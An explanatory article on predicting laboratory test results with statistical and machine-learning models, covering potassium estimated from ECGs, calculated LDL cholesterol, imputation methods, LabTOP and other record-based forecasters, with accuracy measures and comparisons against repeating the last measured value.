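# Predicting laboratory test results with machine learning, and the risks of using the predictions in patient care

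## What laboratory results measure and what it means to predict one

In laboratory result prediction, a statistical or machine-learning model estimates the result of a laboratory test from information that clinicians already have, such as the patient's other tests, diagnoses, drugs, vital signs, heart tracings or scans. An analyte is the substance or quantity that a test measures, such as potassium or hemoglobin. A measured result is a value obtained by analyzing the patient's own specimen, and a predicted result is a model's estimate of that value.

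Potassium that is too high (hyperkalemia) or too low (hypokalemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm, so clinicians want an emergency patient's result soon. Lin, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia*, timed the wait at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. On average, staff drew blood about 26 minutes after the order, and the laboratory reported potassium about 64 minutes after the order. A model that read the patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, had an estimate ready about 43 minutes before the laboratory's result. During that time, a clinician could have had a predicted potassium of, say, 6.1 mmol/L and no measured one. Whether to act on the prediction depends on the quality of both the estimate and the laboratory measurement it stands in for.

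### From specimen to report

Producing a measured result takes several steps. A clinician orders the test, someone draws blood into a labeled tube, and the tube goes to the laboratory. For most chemistry tests, a centrifuge then separates the liquid part of the blood from the cells, and an analyzer measures the concentration. Staff regularly run control materials through the same analyzer to detect drift in its measurements. Before the result is released, software may compare it with the patient's previous one, a step called a delta check. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the laboratory holds the result until someone reviews it. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020) report in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* that a large hospital in Seoul set the limit for an inpatient's potassium at a change of 1.2 mmol/L in either direction. A failed check may mean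 that two tubes were swapped or that the patient's potassium really changed.

Laboratory results can be slow to arrive even where rules limit reporting times. *Logistic analysis of delayed reporting of emergency blood potassium* describes a 1,700-bed Chinese hospital where 57% of emergency potassium reports in 2022 took more than 30 minutes, although the province's limit for such delays was 5% of reports.

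Laboratory testing also produces wrong results, which enter the hospital records that models learn from. Red blood cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if they burst during sampling or transport (hemolysis), the potassium rises in the tube but not in the patient. In *Hyperkalemia or Not?*, Stephan, Riede and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 2,440 emergency patients in Basel whose first potassium was 5.0 mmol/L or more and who had a repeat test the same day. The repeat was normal in 864 of them (35%), and 69% of those 864 first samples showed hemolysis. One of the false results was 29.9 mmol/L, a level no living patient could have. The share of false results among all high results is probably lower than 35%, because physicians chose whom to retest and presumably retested the results they doubted. Stephan and colleagues add that some of the 864 patients may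 have had a real rise that passed quickly, and that in others the repeat may have been the wrong result.

### When two results really differ

The laboratory report lists each result beside a reference interval, the range that holds the central 95% of results in a healthy comparison group. The Seoul laboratory used 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L for potassium. By definition, one healthy person in twenty falls outside the interval on any given test, and a healthy person who has twenty independent tests has about a 64% chance of at least one "abnormal" result.

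The interval describes a group, and a patient's result can change a great deal without leaving it. For creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, the same laboratory's interval ran from 0.70 to 1.40 mg/dL. If a patient's creatinine goes from 0.75 to 1.35, it has risen by 80%, but both results are within the interval. The Croatian national recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* therefore advise laboratories to judge tests like this by the change between a patient's own results.

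Some change means nothing, however. Each person has a set point for each analyte, and the concentration wanders around it; *Variation in Laboratory Reports* gives the name within-subject biological variation to the random part of this wandering. The analyzer adds scatter of its own, so the same sample run twice gives slightly different numbers. Laboratories express both as coefficients of variation, meaning the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. With CV_I for the person and CV_A for the analyzer, the reference change value (RCV) is the percentage difference between two results that these two sources of variation would rarely produce by themselves:

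RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

The formula includes √2 because both results are subject to this variation. Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. For potassium, Hong and colleagues used a CV_I of 4.6% and a CV_A of 1.4%. The square root of the summed squares is 4.8%, and multiplying by 1.96 and √2 gives 13.3%. For a patient who starts at 4.0 mmol/L, that is 0.53 mmol/L. A second result of 4.5 is compatible with no real change, but 4.6 probably reflects one. The same calculation gives 3.4% for sodium and 103% for direct bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears.

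The formula is less exact than it looks. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out that it assumes everyone has the same within-person variation. Laboratories also use different inputs. At 99% confidence, Hong and colleagues calculated a limit of 27% for creatinine, while the laboratory in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* calculated 19%. Hospital patients' results also vary more than the formula allows for. When Hong and colleagues applied the 95% limit to pairs of results from inpatients, 18% of the potassium pairs exceeded it, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance alone.

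### Estimating, forecasting and classifying

Researchers use the word "prediction" for several different jobs, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at another.

A model can estimate a result from other data collected at about the same time, such as estimating potassium from a heart tracing recorded a few minutes before the blood draw. When the purpose is to fill a gap in a record, researchers call this imputation. In *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) hid a creatinine value that a laboratory had measured and had the model recover it from the results around it. Those can include later results, which a researcher can use to repair an old record but a clinician at the bedside does not yet have.

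Forecasting uses only data from before a cutoff time to predict a result after it. For example, a model might predict tomorrow's potassium from everything recorded up to tonight. Any forecasting model has to do better than the last-value baseline, which repeats the patient's most recent measured result and is surprisingly hard to beat. Mehdizavareh and colleagues forecast 13 analytes over a week in intensive care, and the baseline was very competitive on the first day, then lost accuracy quickly. Over the whole week, the baseline's error, scaled to each analyte's range, was 0.320, and their model's was 0.297, about 7% lower. On the imputation task in the same database, the model's error was only 0.204, but that task covered a larger group of patients, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.297 for forecasting.

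The two jobs can be separated by only an hour or two. In *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues (2026) built models that estimate 18 analytes every hour in intensive care. They did not let the models use any of those blood results from the current hour or the hour before, because a clinician deciding whether to order a test might not have them yet. Including those results would probably have improved the models' scores but made the models less useful.

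Often it is enough to predict a result's category rather than its exact value. *Advantages and Limitations of Anticipating Laboratory Test Results* (Mohammad, Theisen-Toupal and Arnaout, 2014) tried to predict whether a result would be high, low or normal. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) instead predicted whether a repeat complete blood count (CBC, a common panel that includes hemoglobin, white cells and platelets) would be stable, meaning close enough to the last one that repeating it adds little. Normal and stable are different targets. A patient with chronic kidney failure can have the same abnormal creatinine every morning, while the patient whose creatinine went from 0.75 to 1.35 had a large change within the normal range.

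### Why anyone wants a predicted result

The most obvious reason to predict a result is to avoid the delay of testing, and the Taiwanese timings show how long that delay is. Prediction could also reduce the number of blood draws. According to Mamandipoor and colleagues, repeated draws in intensive care can cause anemia, infection, discomfort, and false-positive findings that lead to further tests. A third reason is cost, since testing is so common. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* reports that nearly 80% of emergency patients have laboratory tests, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and that hospitals would like to drop the unnecessary ones.

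Gaps in the record matter more to researchers and software developers than to clinicians at the bedside. Mamandipoor and colleagues had measured values for lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, in only 3.6% of the intensive-care hours they studied. A program that recalculates a patient's risk every hour needs a value for each of the remaining hours too. Records are even sparser outside intensive care. Jason Baron, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Albert (2020) that "no outpatient has a CBC [complete blood count] every day."

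Baron's group also had in mind a use for predictions that doesn't involve skipping tests. Ferritin, a protein that stores iron, falls in iron deficiency but rises with inflammation, so a patient with both can have a normal ferritin result and too little iron. The group predicted ferritin from the patient's other tests and looked for cases where the predicted and measured results disagreed. Baron's colleague Anand Dighe told Albert that such a disagreement was almost always an important signal.

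Whether a model can predict a laboratory result is a separate question from how far the prediction could replace the measurement. Mamandipoor and colleagues state that their estimates are not meant to replace tests that a patient clinically needs.

### An old example: calculated LDL cholesterol

Laboratories have been reporting results that nobody measured for half a century. LDL cholesterol, the form that doctors treat to prevent heart attacks, once required a slow separation of the blood's fat-carrying particles in an ultracentrifuge. In 1972 William Friedewald and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a shortcut, with all values in mg/dL:

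LDL cholesterol = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides / 5

*New Methods for Calculating LDL-Cholesterol and Related Biomarkers of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Wolska, Mansourian and colleagues, 2026) explains how LDL cholesterol can be estimated from other measurements. In a fasting sample, cholesterol travels on LDL, HDL and very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL). The laboratory can easily measure total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. VLDL carries roughly five parts of triglyceride to one of cholesterol, so dividing the triglycerides by five gives an estimate of VLDL cholesterol. With total cholesterol of 200, HDL cholesterol of 50 and triglycerides of 150, the estimated LDL cholesterol is 200 − 50 − 30 = 120.

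The Friedewald formula is a small prediction model fitted to 448 patients from a lipid clinic, and its errors are well known. Its assumed five-to-one ratio of triglycerides to VLDL cholesterol becomes less accurate as triglycerides rise, which makes the LDL estimate too low, and laboratories generally do not use the formula above 400 mg/dL. The estimate is too high in familial dysbetalipoproteinemia, an inherited disorder in which VLDL carries extra cholesterol. When LDL is low, an error in the VLDL term is large relative to the result. Wolska and colleagues report that in up to a third of people with a Friedewald value under 70 mg/dL, the value was falsely low, by as much as 30 mg/dL. Some of them were presumably high-risk patients who needed more treatment than they got.

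Newer equations do better, but experts disagree about which is best. The Martin-Hopkins equation of 2013 replaces the fixed 5 in Friedewald's formula with a divisor from a 180-cell table, and the Sampson-NIH equation of 2020 adds nonlinear terms. *Comparison of Methods to Estimate Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol* covers 111,939 patients with triglycerides of 400 to 799 mg/dL. Friedewald's formula put 19.3% of them in the right LDL class, Sampson's 40.4%, and an extended Martin-Hopkins version 62.1%. Wolska and colleagues, who include Sampson, object that the developers of Martin-Hopkins fitted it to a rapid centrifuge method that itself overestimates LDL when triglycerides are high. The dispute is thus partly about which measurement to treat as correct, and better fitting can't settle that. Machine-learning models have since been tried, as in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning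 Models and Conventional Formulas*, and they have the same problem.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual measure of error for a model that outputs a number is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and measured results. For the Taiwanese potassium model it was about 0.365 mmol/L. Based on the Seoul figures, biological and analytical variation alone would make two blood draws from a steady patient at 4.0 mmol/L differ by about 0.2 mmol/L on average. The model's average error was roughly twice that.

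Sensitivity is the share of patients with an abnormality whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Clinicians know whether the model flagged a patient and want to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the abnormality, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not.

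All four measures depend on the alarm threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC uses only the ranking, it can miss large errors in the predicted probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though patients at extreme risk would then appear safe. They also hold that no AUROC value is high enough to certify a model as useful, because the measure does not account for the consequences of mistakes.

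AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between a model's predictions and what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted 10% chance of hyperkalemia will have it, and patients with a predicted potassium of 5.0 will have measured results that average about 5.0. *Has the Flood Entered the Basement?* (Ronzio, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in laboratory medicine. The most common measures in those studies were AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, the predictive values and the F-score (a blend of sensitivity and positive predictive value), and did not include calibration.

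Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is, and dangerous results are usually rare. In *The impact of hyperkalemia on ICU admission and mortality*, a Chinese study, 2.98% of emergency patients had hyperkalemia. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have it, and that a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Hyperkalemia | No hyperkalemia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
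| Alarm | 27 | 194 | 221 |
| No alarm | 3 | 776 | 779 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 221 alarms, 27 are correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Of the 779 all-clears, 776 are correct, a negative predictive value of 99.6%. The negative predictive value is high largely because 97% of these patients did not have hyperkalemia. If 300 of the 1,000 had it, as might happen among patients with failing kidneys, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 66% and a negative predictive value of 95%.

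Real figures resemble the invented ones. In the two hospitals that Lin and colleagues studied, 1.4% to 2.1% of visits had a potassium of 5.5 mmol/L or more. At that threshold, the model had a positive predictive value of 10% to 15% and a negative predictive value of 99.7% to 99.8%. Its AUROC for potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or more was above 0.95.

Whether seven false alarms for each true one is too many depends on what clinicians do in response. Van Calster and colleagues link the threshold for acting to this trade-off, so a clinician who acts at a 10% probability accepts up to nine false positives for every true positive. If the alarm only moves a blood sample to the front of the queue, seven false alarms for each true one is easily acceptable. If clinicians respond by immediately giving potassium-lowering drugs, 194 patients in the example would get a treatment they did not need and be exposed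 to its risks.

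## Predicting results from other tests and the patient record

Iron deficiency changes the results of several blood tests. As iron stores run down, ferritin falls, the bone marrow makes smaller red cells, and in time hemoglobin drops. A clinician who sees small red cells and low hemoglobin can therefore guess that ferritin is low before anyone measures it. Results that depend on the same organ also change together. The kidneys clear both creatinine and urea, so both rise when the kidneys fail, and potassium often rises with them.

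Some test results are calculated from others. Laboratories calculate the anion gap, a check for excess acid in the blood, by adding sodium and potassium and subtracting chloride and bicarbonate. With values of 140, 4, 104 and 24 mmol/L, the gap is 16 mmol/L. Mohammad and colleagues first confirmed that their method could rediscover this relationship. For the real predictions, they removed such components from the inputs, because a model that relearns the laboratory's formula provides no new information.

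The most informative input is usually the patient's previous result for the same test. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nearly two billion measurements to calculate the individuality index, which is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people. The index was about 0.2 to 0.6 for red-cell measures such as average cell size. It was about 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, glucose, sodium and calcium, so one person's results for these tests vary over time about as much as results vary between people.

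The index gives a rough idea of how far a previous result can help. Suppose that a person's results scatter at random around a fixed set point. The correlation ρ between two of those results then depends only on the index I:

ρ = 1 / (1 + I²)

An index of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.92, and an index of 1 gives 0.50. Results from samples taken a few hours apart usually correlate more closely, because whatever disturbed the first result is often still present when the second sample is taken.

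### Two early studies in Boston

Mohammad and colleagues used ten years of records, containing 69.4 million blood tests, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a 585-bed hospital. They studied 170 tests that the hospital ran itself and 81 that it sent to outside laboratories. The inputs were the patient's age, sex, recent diagnoses and blood results from the previous seven days. They used two standard methods, a form of regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and classification trees. To screen out accidental patterns in the regression, they repeated it on different random splits of the data and kept only the inputs that appeared in most of the resulting models.

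Predictions for the sent-out tests were mostly poor. Regression produced rules for only 11 of the 81 tests, with an average AUROC of 0.69. Trees produced rules for 60, but only five of those reached an AUROC of 0.75. Predictions for the hospital's own tests looked better, and more than a dozen rules had a positive or negative predictive value of at least 0.95. But nearly all of these rules relied on the same test's result from the past week. For example, the regression rule for high calcium used only the previous calcium result.

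Some of the published predictive values cannot be right as labeled. For the regression rule that predicts high potassium, Mohammad and colleagues list a positive predictive value of 0.97 and a negative predictive value of 0.32. If 97% of the flagged results were high, and 68% of the unflagged ones were too, then at least 68% of all the potassium results were high. The rule for low potassium has almost the same pair of values, which would make at least 68% of results low, and both cannot be true. The two labels are most likely reversed. In that case, predictions that potassium would not be high were right 97% of the time, and predictions that it would be high were right only 32% of the time, which would fit how rare high potassium is. It would also undercut Mohammad and colleagues' remark that their rules were more dependable when they predicted an abnormal result than a normal one.

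Mohammad and colleagues concluded that the rules could rarely replace a test. They suggested that vital signs, symptoms and examination findings might improve the predictions.

Two years later, Luo, Szolovits, Dighe and Baron (2016) published the ferritin work that Baron and Dighe had described to Albert. *Using Machine Learning to Predict Laboratory Test Results* predicted ferritin from the patient's demographic details and other tests. Karpov, Petrenkov and Raiman (2025), in *Universal Laboratory Model*, list the study's dataset size as 5,128 and its methods as several kinds of linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The best AUROC for separating abnormal from normal ferritin was 0.97. Unlike Mohammad's best rules, these predictions used relationships between different tests.

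Luo's team then reviewed selected cases, comparing the predicted ferritin with the measured one. In some, the prediction seemed to reflect the patient's iron status better than the measurement did, as can happen when inflammation has raised the ferritin. These cases count as errors in the model's accuracy score, even though the prediction was arguably more useful. Because the team chose which cases to review, the study can't establish how often the prediction is better.

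### Trees and tree ensembles

A classification tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To grow one for low ferritin, a program tries every possible cutoff for each input and keeps the split that best separates low results from the others, for example an average red-cell volume below 78 femtoliters. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups and their subgroups. Mohammad and colleagues stopped splitting a group when it had fewer than 20 records or when no further split improved the tree enough. They then pruned the branches that did not improve predictions in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the tree on records left out while growing it.

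A single tree is easy to follow but unstable, because a small change in the data can alter the first split and everything below it. Ensembles reduce this problem by combining many trees. In a random forest, the program grows each tree on a different random sample of patients, considers only some of the inputs at each split, and averages the trees' predictions.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Suppose the model starts by predicting the average potassium, 4.1 mmol/L, for everyone, and one patient's measured potassium is 5.6, an error of 1.5. The first tree puts this patient in a group with high creatinine, where the average error is 0.6. The program adds a fraction of that, say a tenth, to the prediction, which becomes 4.16 and leaves an error of 1.44. The program fits the next tree to the remaining errors and repeats this, often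 for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

The accuracy of boosted trees depends heavily on how people prepare the inputs. To treat all methods alike, Mehdizavareh and colleagues gave XGBoost only the times, the values and a record of which tests were present, without the usual summaries such as the latest value or the recent trend. Its scaled error for forecasting a week of intensive-care results was 0.385, worse than repeating the last value (0.320) or predicting an average (0.349). This result is a poor guide to how boosted trees perform when skilled people prepare the inputs.

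### Filling in missing results

Most statistical methods need a table with a value in every cell, but patients rarely have every test. Mohammad's regression dropped any record that lacked one of its inputs. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) reviews studies of models that predict how patients will fare after surgery, of which 22 dropped incomplete records and 93 filled in the missing values. Dropping records wastes data and biases the sample toward patients whose doctors ordered many tests.

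The simplest kind of imputation puts the average or median in each gap. That treats a patient with failing kidneys and no potassium result as having an ordinary potassium. A better method, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), uses the links between tests:

1. Fill every gap with a rough guess, such as the average.
2. Take one analyte, say potassium. Using the patients who have a measured potassium, fit a model that predicts it from all the other columns.
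3. Replace the guessed potassium values with that model's predictions, adding some random variation.
4. Do the same for the next analyte, and cycle through all the columns several times.
5. Repeat the whole process to produce several completed tables.

Close agreement between the tables on a missing value means that the other results determine it well. If the tables differ, many values are plausible, and any later analysis should reflect that uncertainty, which a single completed table does not show.

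MissForest follows a similar cycle but uses random forests to make the predictions, so it can pick up thresholds and combinations that a linear equation would miss. According to Karpov and colleagues, Luo's team tried simple averages, two versions of MICE and MissForest before predicting ferritin. *IMAGIC-500* (2025), a benchmark built on an artificial population, found that MissForest was still among the most effective and stable methods, even compared with deep-learning models, and was much faster. But that population has no series of blood tests, so the benchmark didn't test how well the methods work when a patient's own earlier and later results are available.

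A very simple method does well with such a series. On their imputation task, Mehdizavareh and colleagues also estimated each hidden result by drawing a straight line between the measurements before and after it. At hospitals that had supplied no training data, this method's scaled error was 0.237, the same as for the strongest competing neural network and not far above the 0.204 of their own model. However, the method requires a later measurement, so it can be used only on past records.

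### A model that needs no filling in

Karpov and colleagues argue that every imputation method makes assumptions about the data and therefore distorts it. Their Universal Laboratory Model avoids this problem by treating a laboratory report as a set of test names and values instead of a row in a table, so a test that nobody ran is absent from the set.

The model uses a language model to turn each test's name into a list of numbers that reflects the name's meaning. It multiplies this list by the patient's result for that test and adds an adjustment learned in training. An attention step then adjusts the numbers for each result using a weighted mix of the numbers for the others, so that a low hemoglobin can count differently when the red cells are also small. In a second attention step, the name of the test to be predicted determines which results get the most weight. The model then outputs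 the probability that this test would be abnormal.

The data included 1,173,403 reports from commercial laboratories in Russia, which Karpov and colleagues split at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table compares the model with a small conventional neural network. The predictive values and the share of abnormal results are calculated from the counts of right and wrong predictions in the paper.

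| Predicted abnormality | Share abnormal | AUROC, small network | AUROC, Universal Laboratory Model | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 5% | 0.802 | 0.824 | 13% | 98% |
| High cholesterol | 58% | 0.757 | 0.779 | 77% | 63% |
| Low ferritin | 11% | 0.889 | 0.897 | 35% | 97% |
| High uric acid | 14% | 0.715 | 0.797 | 28% | 93% |

The model uses a single report, with no earlier results from the same patient, so its accuracy comes entirely from age, sex and the links between different tests. Those links help predict ferritin, but about two in three predictions of low ferritin were still wrong. Such a model might help identify which patients should have a ferritin test, but it could hardly replace the test.

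The gains over the small network are modest except for uric acid, and Karpov and colleagues did not run tree ensembles on the same data, so it isn't clear that the new design beats older methods. Their ferritin AUROC is also lower than the 0.97 that Luo's team reached, but the two studies used different cutoffs for low ferritin, so comparing the AUROCs doesn't show which method is better. Karpov and colleagues also point out that earlier studies mostly used small datasets from single hospitals, often with a high proportion of sick patients, which makes performance look better than it is.

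### LabTOP: predicting a result digit by digit

*LabTOP* (Im, Oh and Choi, 2025) instead used as much of the patient's history as would fit. Most earlier models predicted a few chosen tests, or only whether a result would be high or low. LabTOP predicts the numerical result of any of several dozen tests. It has the same design as GPT-2, an early language model that generates text one piece (token) at a time, but was trained on intensive-care records.

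They first wrote each patient's record out as text. A creatinine result of 1.23 mg/dL becomes the words "labevent creatinine", the number split into single characters (1 . 2 3), and the unit mg/dL. Drug doses, fluids, procedures and other events are converted the same way. Four special tokens before each event give the day of the stay, the day of the week, the hour, and the minute rounded to ten-minute steps. The text begins with the patient's sex, age and race.

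An ordinary language model learns to predict every token in its training text. Im and colleagues instead trained LabTOP to predict only the tokens for laboratory values, their units and the marker that ends each event. The model still uses drugs and procedures as context.

To get a prediction, a user supplies everything recorded before a given time, followed by that time and the name of a test. The model picks the most probable first digit, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for each character until it reaches the end marker. For example, if it generates "2", "4", ".", "0" and the unit for a bicarbonate test, the predicted result is 24.0 mEq/L. The probabilities of the digits also give a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

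Im and colleagues trained and tested a separate model on each of three databases: MIMIC-IV from Boston, eICU from many US hospitals, and HiRID from Bern, Switzerland. The MIMIC-IV test set had about 1.8 million results from 9,152 intensive-care stays. The training and test sets shared no patients but came from the same hospitals, so the study included no external validation.

They used two measures of error. The normalized error is the mean absolute error divided by the range between the analyte's 1st and 99th percentiles. If that range were 2.9 to 5.9 mmol/L for potassium, a mean absolute error of 0.3 mmol/L would give a normalized error of 0.10. The percentage error divides each difference between the predicted and measured values by their average, so a prediction of 4.4 for a measured 4.0 is off by 9.5%. The table lists the normalized error first.

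| Method | MIMIC-IV | eICU | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value baseline | 0.090 / 17.6% | 0.102 / 18.3% | 0.101 / 16.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.083 / 20.4% | 0.475 / 45.9% | 0.100 / 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.195 / 19.7% | 0.230 / 21.2% | 0.165 / 21.2% |
| LabTOP | 0.064 / 14.8% | 0.080 / 16.0% | 0.083 / 16.8% |

LabTOP had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons. XGBoost was a weaker baseline than it could have been, because its inputs were the count, average, minimum and maximum of each past item, but not the most recent value. Its error on eICU was more than four times that of the last-value baseline, which suggests that something else also went wrong there.

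#### Which design choices mattered

Im and colleagues retrained the model on MIMIC-IV with parts of the design changed. Sorting numbers into 5, 10 or 20 bins gave normalized errors of 0.077, 0.072 and 0.067, compared with 0.064 for separate digits. Most of the benefit of digits thus came from finer resolution, since 20 bins did nearly as well. Replacing the written names of events with codes had a larger effect, raising the error to 0.098, although some of that increase came from also sorting values into 10 bins. The error rose to 0.106 when the coded version had to predict every token and not just the laboratory values.

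Replacing clock times with the number of minutes since the previous event made the biggest difference, raising the error to 0.134. Im and colleagues argue that clock time carries information about meals, fasting and morning blood draws. That is plausible for glucose, but 0.134 is much worse than the 0.090 from repeating the last value, which was usually available in the model's input. The model without clock times probably also failed for some other reason, so the comparison likely exaggerates their value.

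Adding drug and procedure events to the input generally improved predictions when the model could take in 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the added events crowded out older results and made predictions worse. Model size made little difference. The error was 0.069 with 11 million parameters and 0.063 with 110 million.

The average potassium error was 0.32 mmol/L on eICU and 0.26 on HiRID, but 0.84 on MIMIC-IV, where it also varied widely between training runs. For comparison, two blood draws from a stable patient would differ by about 0.2. The percentage error on MIMIC-IV was only about 5%, or 0.2 mmol/L for a potassium of 4. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is a few very large errors. A model that writes numbers one character at a time can turn 4.1 into 41 by leaving out the decimal point, which a model with a single numerical output would not do.

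### How much of the accuracy is persistence

Persistence is the tendency of a patient's results to stay close to the previous ones. The last-value baseline relies only on this, predicting that the next result will equal the last. LabTOP also uses drugs, fluids, procedures, other tests and older results, which together lowered the normalized error by 29% on MIMIC-IV, 22% on eICU and 18% on HiRID compared with the baseline.

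Some of even that gain may come from the first test of a stay, when the baseline has no previous result to copy and uses the average for all patients instead. Im and colleagues also reported errors separately for results that followed an earlier one within 24 hours and for those that followed after a longer gap. The baseline's error was 0.072 in the first group and 0.076 in the second, compared with 0.090 overall. The difference presumably comes from first tests, which belong to neither group. LabTOP's error was 25% lower than the baseline's in the first group and 33% lower in the second.

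On HiRID, the baseline had a lower percentage error than LabTOP (15.98% against 16.83%). Im and colleagues attribute this to more frequent testing. Results for the same test were about 13 hours apart on average in HiRID, 16 in MIMIC-IV and 20 in eICU, so the last value was typically more recent in HiRID. LabTOP still had the lower normalized error on HiRID. Large errors weigh heavily in the normalized error, while small errors at low values count for more in the percentage error, so LabTOP may have avoided some of the baseline's large errors while being slightly further off on many routine results.

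LabTOP's advantage over the baseline was also smaller for abnormal results, where it would matter most. On MIMIC-IV, its normalized error was 0.051 against the baseline's 0.081 for results inside the reference interval, and 0.084 against 0.104 for abnormal results. The percentage errors for abnormal results were almost identical, at 17.6% for LabTOP and 17.8% for the baseline.

### Generative models of the health record

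LabTOP belongs to a family of models that learn to continue a patient's record. Many are foundation models, which developers train once on large amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORA, a model trained to predict when each kind of event will next happen and, for a laboratory test, what its value will be. The researchers tested how well ORA and similar models could forecast laboratory results four hours before the test in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from MIMIC-IV and from Columbia University's hospital in New York.

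They scored forecasts by R², which compares a method's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, the average scores 0, and anything worse than the average is negative. If successive results have the same average and spread, and a correlation of ρ, then copying the last value has

R² = 2ρ − 1

With a correlation of 0.5, copying does no better than predicting the average. There is a better way to use the same number, which is to move it part of the way back:

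forecast = average + ρ × (last value − average)

Suppose the average glucose is 140 mg/dL, the patient's last value was 240, and ρ is 0.5. Copying the last value gives a forecast of 240, and adjusting it toward the average gives 190. The adjusted forecast has an R² of ρ², which is never lower than the R² of copying, 2ρ − 1. A model can therefore beat the last-value baseline without using any other information about the patient.

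The first and last columns of the table below are from Jing and colleagues, and the middle column follows from these formulas. PaO2 is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood.

| Hospital and analyte | R², copying the last value | R², adjusted last value (calculated) | R², best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, creatinine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Boston, platelets | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Boston, glucose | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
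| Boston, PaO2 | −0.43 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| New York, creatinine | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| New York, platelets | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| New York, glucose | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

For creatinine and platelets in Boston, copying the patient's last result was more accurate than any of the 13 models. The average creatinine error was 0.19 mg/dL for copying and 0.35 mg/dL for the best model. The design of the evaluation probably explains much of this gap. ORA sorts all numerical values into shared bins, which makes the last result less precise, and Jing and colleagues then fitted a simple linear equation to each model's summary of the patient. The comparison therefore measures how well the summaries preserve a recent result, which a hospital could easily supply separately.

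The Boston glucose figures could make the models look more useful than they were. The models clearly beat copying the last value, but by this calculation the adjusted last value alone would have done at least as well. The predictions for PaO2 in Boston and glucose in New York do seem to have drawn on information beyond the last value. Both measurements can change within hours in response to treatment, such as a new ventilator setting or a dose of insulin. The calculation is approximate because the average and spread of sick patients' results change over time.

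A test of another model fits this pattern. The model in *ICare-DT* (2026) updates its forecasts for intensive-care patients every hour. In 11 of 12 settings on eICU, these forecasts were more accurate than using the last measured value as the forecast, though the developers had not preregistered this comparison. To find the source of the benefit from updating, they also withheld a patient's new data or replaced it with another patient's. The benefit came from the patient's own measurements, but they could not trace it to anything beyond the last measured value of the analyte they were forecasting.

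Models that use only laboratory results also improve moderately on the baseline. Shah and colleagues trained a model on 3.4 million sequences of results to predict the next result in each. Its mean absolute error was 5.9, compared with 7.3 when the last value was used as the prediction. These figures combine 30 analytes with different units, so only the relative reduction of 19% means much. ARIMA, an older statistical forecasting method, had an error of 6.7, achieving more than two-fifths of the model's improvement.

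Mehdizavareh and colleagues used a generative model to supply training data. They trained one network on Boston records to produce artificial patients, including when staff would test them, since the timing of tests is itself informative. They then trained a second network to make predictions for these artificial patients and applied it unchanged to eICU, where its scaled forecasting error was 0.297. When they trained the same network on the real Boston records instead, the error was 0.325, slightly worse than repeating the last value. Training on artificial patients seems to have improved the model's predictions at new hospitals, but its error was barely lower than the best competing forecaster's, which was 0.299.

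Because persistence differs so much between analytes, an average over all of them can hide successes and failures. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) scores each variable separately, comparing its model with six other forecasters at 6 to 48 hours in three databases. Separate scores let a hospital check the results for the particular test it cares about.

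### General-purpose language models

General-purpose language models have medical knowledge but no special training in forecasting laboratory results. Im and colleagues gave a November 2024 version of GPT-4o the written record and asked it to predict the next laboratory values. Its normalized error on MIMIC-IV was 0.195, about twice the error from copying the last value, even though the text it received usually included that value. To limit costs, they tested it on only a tenth of the test set, which cost about $500 in total.

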